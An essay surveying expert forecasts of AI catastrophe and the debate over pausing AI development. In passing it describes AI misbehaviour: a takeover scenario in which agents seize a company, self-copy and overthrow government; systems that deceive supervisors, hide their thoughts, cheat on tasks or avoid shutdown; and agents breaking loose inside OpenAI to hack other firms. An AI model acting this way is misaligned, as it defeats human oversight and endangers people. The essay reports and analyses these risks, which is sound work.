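Forecasters who spent longer on the question in 2022 gave much lower numbers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risk from several threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other, with incentives to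 share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

People who work on preventing such disasters gave much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

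These attendees mostly work on existential risk because they already consider it serious, so their median doesn't represent AI experts in general. They know the subject well, but anyone who studied it and decided the risk was negligible would probably not have been at the meeting. They also expected AGI early, with a median forecast of 2033 for AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates.

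The widest gap comes from a project whose organizers chose participants because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes eight weeks of work in spring 2023 by 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. By the end, the median skeptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent.

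| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Skeptics in the adversarial project | Spring 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants in the same project | Spring 2023 | The same | 20% |
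| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The outcomes in the table differ a good deal. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' full report on the adversarial project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which annual world output stays below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A future in which AI made all important decisions while billions of people lived comfortably would not meet this definition, but many people would call it permanent disempowerment.

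The safety leaders didn't agree on what disempowerment meant either. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but didn't think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The leaders' 25 percent therefore includes outcomes in which people survive.

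### Why weeks of argument changed so little

The adversarial project is the most careful attempt so far to find out why informed people disagree about the danger. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the work. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and on video calls.

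The skeptics had started at 0.10 percent and the concerned group at 25 percent, so the gap narrowed slightly, though only partly because of the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

A lack of effort doesn't explain the deadlock. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut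 down. On average, participants expected the answer to reduce the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Some cruxes mattered more to individuals. At least half of the participants in each group had one that was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and considers an event with a one-in-five chance of happening. Her estimate would fall to about 6 percent if the event happened and rise to about 30 percent if it didn't. In their matching example, a skeptic who starts at 1 percent would rise to 3.4 percent or fall to 0.4 percent. Even if both received the news that brought their estimates closest together, the concerned participant would still see nearly twice as much risk.

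The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

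Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this difference to disagreement about how long AI would take to far surpass human ability in every relevant area, including physical ones. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced system. The skeptics also expected society to respond better to the danger.

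The groups were much closer over a longer period. The researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as AI halving the human population or making most people's lives very bad. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of at least one such outcome, and the skeptics gave 30 percent. The skeptics spread this risk fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group placed most of it before 2100. Much of their disagreement was therefore about urgency, since people have far more time to learn about and respond to a danger that is centuries away.

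The groups also reasoned differently. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the skeptics did. The skeptics generally doubted that such arguments could predict the future, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities in real systems would change their minds.

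The project had only 22 participants, so it can't show how common either position is, and it took place more than three years ago. Since then, superforecasters have moved closer to experts on how much AI will matter. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Experts averaged 7.86 and superforecasters 7.50. By spring 2026, the same people averaged 8.06 and 7.89, which cut the gap roughly in half. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad, so these ratings don't show that superforecasters now expect a catastrophe.

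### Whether skeptics know the arguments

Another possible explanation is that many researchers have never studied the case for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, about their opinions and their knowledge of safety concepts. One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it.

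People who knew these concepts were less likely to see AI as an easily controlled tool. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight," meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

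His data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. It barely correlated (0.09) with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Concern may also lead to familiarity, if worried people seek out the safety literature. And the sample included about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program where Field did the study. They know the terms and worry about the risks, so they could account for much of the pattern.

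By contrast, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialized statistical tool used in ordinary machine learning, were more likely to agree that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). A skeptic could use this to argue that concern comes from not understanding how AI works, but that argument would be about as weak as Field's.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions changed only slightly, and he found no significant effect from the readings. This result and the 80 hours that the median skeptic spent on the adversarial project suggest that explaining the arguments to more people would not end the disagreement.

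### What experts would put first

People can mistake a late expected date for a lack of danger. In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni published the results under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity, although he had asked only about timing.

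Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said that Etzioni had criticized Nick Bostrom's use of surveys without addressing the explanation that had made Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influential. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, they also criticized the poll's design and found its results similar to those of Müller and Bostrom. Etzioni responded constructively and apologized.

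The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) called for safety research to begin early, although its two writers expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists typically did. They thought that making such systems safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. Someone could therefore be quite skeptical of early dates and still accept their argument.

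The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, covered priority more directly. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system might do exactly what it was asked and still produce something nobody wanted. This is a version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Forty-one percent called it a very important problem, and another 13 percent put it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems.

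Researchers can call a problem important and hard without contradicting themselves when they say it is no more valuable to work on now than other problems. They may think that useful work has to wait for more advanced systems, or that other problems are just as pressing. The survey included no question about their reasons. The answers date from October 2023, so they are a poor guide to researchers' current views.

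When Grace's team asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with current efforts, 70 percent of respondents said "more," up from 49 percent in 2016. This is the strongest survey evidence that researchers want more attention to safety. But the question covered any research mainly aimed at reducing AI's risks, including work on making AI decisions easier to understand, so someone worried only about present-day failures could answer "more." Respondents also didn't have to say what society should give up to pay for the extra research, which a real decision about priority requires.

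Respondents disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down, even though many wanted more safety research. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose slower than the current speed and 39 percent chose faster. Fifty-five percent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

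Field found a similar mixture of views. In his survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since these figures total 119 percent, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes from less advanced AI, or thought that researchers should take an interest in a danger that everyone else can leave for later.

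Not everyone who gives the danger high odds wants more resources to go toward preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. The organizers of the February 2026 summit asked attendees whether people working on existential risk should give various problems more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The highest average, +0.78, was for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

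Timelines did affect this answer. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward spending less. The negative average doesn't mean the group thought the problem unimportant, because the question was about changes to current spending, and some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget where any increase required a cut elsewhere. A critic pointed out that the organizers' reading list had included widely read memos arguing for more work on human takeovers. The organizers replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

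When the organizers asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, the top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, and advocacy directed at companies. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, although each person could pick up to three fields. These answers differ from those of the 2023 researchers partly because the researchers weren't asked to choose between research and politics.

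Some skeptics in the adversarial project thought the dispute over probabilities mattered less for policy than it seemed. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity dies as to a 25 percent chance, because both are "too damn high." Another said that skeptics consider even a 1 percent risk high. The median skeptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 0.12 percent, but the death of 60 percent of humanity would not count as one if the survivors recovered. The first skeptic's argument is a good reason to take small probabilities seriously, but it doesn't settle how soon governments need to act, because the skeptics expected humans to remain in charge for another four centuries.

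## The case for treating it as an emergency

The people who call for emergency measures think there may be only a year or two left to act. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems may take over AI research within a year or two, and superintelligence could follow soon after.
2. Nobody yet has reliable methods for aligning such systems or for protecting them from theft.
3. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they probably could not get it back.
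4. Laws, treaties and security measures take time, so people must start on them before the evidence is conclusive.

People who consider the singularity an emergency conclude that companies or governments should slow or halt the development of more capable AI now. The best-known defenders of this view are Paul Christiano, the AI Futures Project, Geoffrey Irving (formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They differ considerably in which steps of the argument they are sure of.

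### How soon they expect it

Christiano and the AI Futures Project rely most on early dates. However, Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain, as Häggström (2026) points out in *Timelines are getting crazy short*.

Irving told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. His main uncertainty is whether AI will get good at work that is hard to check, such as planning, as well as at mathematics and code. He expects it will, without any special breakthrough, because companies keep collecting training data for more kinds of task, but he said progress could be slower. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he wrote that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

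Yudkowsky and Soares rely least on dates. Their argument is mainly about what happens once someone builds superintelligence, so it would still hold if that took a long time. In *The Problem* (2025), they and four co-authors wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

### Why they think nobody is ready

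Yudkowsky and Soares are the most confident that alignment will fail. They write in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die," as The Decoder quotes it.

Irving is much less certain. He thinks the leading companies' plans could work. The plans are roughly to train a model to have a good character, use models to supervise stronger models, and watch closely for bad behavior. But he worries that all the evidence for these methods comes from systems that people can still check. In about 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team taught it to write poetry, it produced racist poems. He expects the move from human-level to superhuman AI to be a much bigger change than the move from factual questions to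 poetry.

He also described an experiment at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. Irving thinks there is a good chance that superhuman systems will mislead their supervisors in the same way, and said researchers have no good solution.

According to Patel, Christiano believes no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Better training methods should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take far too long. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are just a year or two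 from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work.

Other informed people have become more optimistic. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. These judgments are a good reason to doubt that failure is nearly certain, but a weaker reason to relax, since even a 5 percent chance of extinction is very high.

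The security argument depends less on theory. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company later stopped development for safety reasons, a rival could steal its models or methods and carry on. Christiano thinks better security would take at least months to put in place, and possibly six to twelve.

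He also doubts that companies would notice in time if things went wrong. Events in summer 2026 support him. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and the public learned only in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied. A delay of two or three months would matter a great deal if AI were improving as fast as Christiano fears.

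### Why a failure might be permanent

Christiano has described a possible takeover in which a group of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and eventually overthrow the government. Irving thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train for, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

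People who hold this view predict different disasters. Christiano estimates the risk of an AI takeover, which some people might survive. He puts it at about 10 percent over the next year and, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), at nearly 50 percent over three years if companies take no proactive steps. Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent, without giving a date. He says the figure is imprecise and reflects how many basic questions remain open.

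Acting on incomplete evidence is justified because the harm could be permanent. With most technologies, people can wait for accidents and then write rules. But Irving argues that the disputes about AI will not be settled until it is too late to change course.

One objection is that smaller failures will come first and give people time to learn. Some have already happened without leading to a global loss of control. Irving replies that current systems may have stopped at small offenses only because they could not manage large ones. He sees no strong reason to think that a system that cheats on small tasks would behave well once it could carry out a bigger plan. His reply shows that the past year's incidents are not reassuring, but it does not show that the first serious failure would be unrecoverable. A bad but recoverable disaster is still possible, and it would probably change policy more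 than any argument has.

### What they ask for

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have based a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on part of this case. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar set out the bill's main terms in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The table compares the bill with two other proposals.

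| Proposed by | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Improvements to training algorithms | Companies can protect their models and methods |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development across the industry | An international agreement to slow down takes over, or talks fail |
| Sanders and Casar | Development of advanced AI | A new federal agency has rules and a review process in place |
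| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | Permanently |

Christiano's request is the narrowest. He wants companies to stop making algorithmic improvements that spread easily and are quick to steal. This would not require a law. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but admits that few people share his view. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he was speaking as a private citizen.

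Accounts differ on how long his pause would last. In Patel's summary, it ends when companies have secured their models and research secrets, which might take a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a pause until both security and alignment are ready. That pause could last far longer, because nobody knows when alignment will be ready.

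The AI Futures Project expects to need many years. It wants to halt research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. In July 2026 it published one proposal for such a deal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called "the least bad plan we currently know of." If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

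The group has also estimated how much time milder measures would gain. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who opposes a pause, has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company maintained it throughout. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These figures come from the same model that badly underestimated recent progress, and Lifland calls the estimates for the longer waiting period highly uncertain. The comparison still suggests that a pause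 in training achieves little if research continues.

Irving wants governments to attempt both a last-minute pause of at least a few months and a longer treaty. He argues that even a short pause could help, because the alignment methods that work may make development two to ten times slower, and companies in a race would not accept that slowdown.

The bill's most extreme provisions are its penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for people who break its rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It also defines superintelligence to include AI that only *matches* human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as AGI, so the permanent ban could apply to products that companies already sell. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie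 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global shutdown, and Yudkowsky has gone as far as proposing military strikes on rogue data centers.

### If early arrival is less likely

If superintelligence has only a 10 percent chance of arriving within the next few years, instead of 50 percent, the argument still holds, but it supports fewer of these demands.

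If nobody slows down, Christiano estimates a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year and a takeover risk of significantly more than 10 percent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply that superintelligence would lead to one roughly 30 percent of the time or more. Someone who accepts that figure but gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving in that period would put the takeover risk at about 3 percent or more. Someone who starts from the same 10 percent but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster is almost certain would put the risk near 10 percent. People who doubt the danger would put it much lower, so at this point the argument depends more on alignment than on dates.

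The case for better security is nearly as strong at 10 percent. Better security would take up to a year to put in place, would be worth having even if superintelligence came in 2045, and would also protect companies from ordinary theft. The case for opening treaty talks also remains strong, because negotiations are slow.

The case for Christiano's pause is less clear. A year without better algorithms would be a real loss for everyone, whether or not superintelligence was near. A 3 percent risk of losing control of the world would probably still justify the pause, but only if it ended when security improved.

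The case for the AI Futures Project's plan to pause first and negotiate afterward weakens more if early dates are unlikely. That order makes sense if AI will probably take over AI research before diplomats can finish. If the chance of that were 10 percent, many people would prefer to negotiate while research continues and to stop only if the signs got worse. The bill's temporary pause also needs early dates to be fairly likely, but its permanent ban depends almost entirely on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

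The call for people to change careers is the demand that weakens most if superintelligence is less likely to arrive soon. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety should switch to work that could bring about a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months, such as lobbying AI companies or the California government. This is sensible if superintelligence is probably about a year away, but if the chance of that is 10 percent, switching would take people away from slower work that would be useful in the other 90 percent of cases.

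### Rivals and political will

The most common objection is that a pause would help China. Amodei writes that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Christiano and the AI Futures Project reply that racing with poor security helps China more. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

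This is a good answer to anyone who wants to race with today's security. Fixing security while research continues would still expose everything the companies discovered during those six to twelve months. The answer is weaker in another respect, because Chinese companies do their own research and would continue it during an American pause. If talks failed and the United States resumed, which is the AI Futures Project's fallback, it would have a smaller lead than it has now.

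Irving accepts that no slowdown would affect every company and country equally, and he thinks people will have to tolerate some unfairness. He thinks a treaty would need technical monitoring as well as human inspectors. He also thinks fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed, and that one company stopping alone might help persuade the others.

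Another objection is that if companies pause in 2027 and nothing alarming happens, they may refuse to pause again in 2030, when it might matter more. Christiano replies that a later pause may not be possible, because somebody could have stolen the models by then. Jurkovic's view of Washington also suggests that there is little political will there to lose now. He would lobby Congress or the White House for a pause only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

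Neither reply shows that a false alarm would do little harm. A pause with a clear purpose, such as fixing security, would probably damage public trust less than one justified by a forecast, because the companies would have achieved something useful even if the forecast were wrong.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026) that AI progress depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into a long AI winter. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, finds this fear strange. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares people who hold it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in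 case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it forever.

Grace is probably right about a permanent delay, but a delay of decades would also be harmful, and wolajacy's point about investment makes a delay that long more plausible. Irving expects the harm to be tolerable because people have barely begun to use existing models. He thinks that if progress stopped for ten years, people would still be finding better uses for them. When his interviewer asked why the benefits did not yet show in growth statistics, he pointed mainly to how much people already use AI for coding and to his own experience.

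## The case for preparing now without emergency measures

Some people think an intelligence explosion is likely enough that governments and companies should plan for it now. But they do not think the evidence yet justifies the most drastic steps, such as a long pause or a ban on AI development. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took roughly this position in his November 2026 conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo.

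### Doubts about speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the outlook of people who expect a singularity soon into three claims:

1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every mental task.
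3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, although electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

Each claim combines a direction with a speed or scale, and Williams thinks the best skeptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. Someone persuaded by these arguments would expect slower self-improvement, a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual changes to daily life. That person would still expect AI to take over more of AI research and to overtake people at more kinds of thinking.

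Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible skepticism. Responsible skeptics accept that AI is improving fast, and they don't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. One of their reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen. A forecast that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years therefore needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary forecast.

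That is a sound starting point, but much evidence has emerged since. Williams points out that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results support the first two claims much more than the third, because progress in mathematics and software doesn't depend on changes in factories or hospitals.

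Williams concludes that none of the skeptical arguments he knows is decisive, so skeptics have to allow that the other side may be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also thinks it matters a great deal that the direction is right. But the direction alone doesn't make preparation urgent, because superintelligence could be so far off that today's plans would be useless. The case for preparing now also depends on finding problems where early work would stay useful, or where nobody could do the work later.

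### Why Erdil would not pause yet

Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano is about a "software-only singularity," in which AI systems keep finding ways to get more research out of a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. For an intelligence explosion, these gains would have to produce something like ten years of progress in six months before running out. Erdil thinks this could happen in the next three years, but he doesn't see enough evidence to call it likely.

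Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for large amounts of data to learn, to "melt away" once AI research is fully automated and progress speeds up. He partly assumes what Erdil doubts, since better use of data is one of the gains the feedback loop would have to produce.

There is also a political argument for waiting. Patel's subtitle for the episode is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." The time gained by a pause helps only if people use it well. If most politicians and voters don't yet believe that superintelligence is possible, they may spend that time arguing about whether the pause was necessary. *Explaining the Joke*, a blog post that favors pausing, lists similar worries. Campaigners could use up political capital they will need later, or look like alarmists. Their effort could also be wasted if no significant pause is possible until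 AI has failed in some undeniable way.

These are guesses about politics, and a pause could have the opposite effect. A company that gave up its most valuable research would show that it believed its own warnings, which might persuade people more than another open letter would.

### What has to start now and what can wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) of the research organization Forethought try to work out which preparations can't wait. They expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To show why this would be hard to handle, they imagine the past century's history running ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real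 negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth working on in advance. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make all other work irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve every other problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is a reason to leave some work until later. For example, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, a bigger search using today's methods would help only until then.

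They think the argument fails for problems that arrive before superintelligent help does, and for problems where the help would arrive in time but after the best opportunity to act. The table gives some of their examples.

| Problem | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power | Now | They could do it with less advanced AI, and would then control the superintelligence |
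| AI that distorts public debate | Now | It may arrive before AI that can help govern it |
| A US–China deal to share power and benefits | Now | The winner of a race would have little reason to share |
| Rules for using resources in space | Now | Countries may reach major new agreements around 2027, and the last important one has stood for nearly 60 years |
| Searching for new drugs by today's methods | Mostly later | AI may soon make the early work unnecessary |
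| Nanotechnology | Mostly later, though a few people should become experts | It will probably come late, when better help is available |

The proposed deal between the United States and China depends on neither country knowing who will win. Suppose one of them has a 20 percent chance of ending up with all the world's power and resources. Its expected share is 20 percent, the same as under a deal that guaranteed it a fifth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it should prefer the guarantee, because a fifth of a vastly richer world would buy most of what a country could want. But once a country has won, it can keep everything, so it no longer has this reason to share. The deal's obvious weakness is that the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very difficult, though they hope AI could help.

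Getting competent and responsible people into power is some of the slowest preparation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want it done before an intelligence explosion starts. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their positions for years, so those in charge when it starts will probably still be in charge when it ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want these leaders to learn the subject early, because they may not have time to catch up later.

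### Measures short of a pause

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point when AI has automated half the labor of machine learning researchers. Without that agreement, people may never agree that something serious is happening if every advance is modest. Companies can also make "if-then" commitments to put certain protections in place if tests find a dangerous new ability. Until then, the commitments require little beyond running the tests.

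A more ordinary measure is to let civil servants use the best AI available, which would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing in 2025, officials working in sensitive areas in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models, although the public could. Governments would need time to change their purchasing rules, agree on confidentiality terms with AI companies and train staff.

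Companies can also decide now how their models should behave in rare but dangerous situations. Suppose a model's instructions tell it both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide how sure the model must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Clear instructions for such cases would make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power, provided the models follow them.

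Governments could also develop the means to slow AI down before deciding whether to use them. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They were concerned that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of coordinating a slowdown.

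The research organization RAND recommends a similar strategy for the United States. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND argues that the government should spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. For example, the government would prepare emergency plans and fund technology to verify international agreements. But RAND also wants to secure an American geopolitical advantage, and pursuing that could make China less willing to sign such agreements.

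MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster algorithmic progress now could make a later explosion less abrupt, because fewer software improvements would remain to be found and AI would run short of computing power sooner. This conflicts directly with Christiano's proposed pause on better algorithms. Their suggestion made more sense in March 2025, when they thought the explosion might well begin within a decade. If it is only a year away, speeding up research would leave people even less time to prepare.

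### Whether waiting for evidence means waiting too long

In September 2026, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act because "the window for action may close" (Stan, 2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the general point, writing that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. People insure against fires that will probably never happen because insurance is cheap compared with a house. A long pause in AI development is more like moving out, and most people would want signs of a fire before doing that.

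Katja Grace disagrees with this kind of caution because she thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She may be right about a short pause, but a lasting ban could do serious harm of a different kind. At a DealBook conference panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state," according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*.

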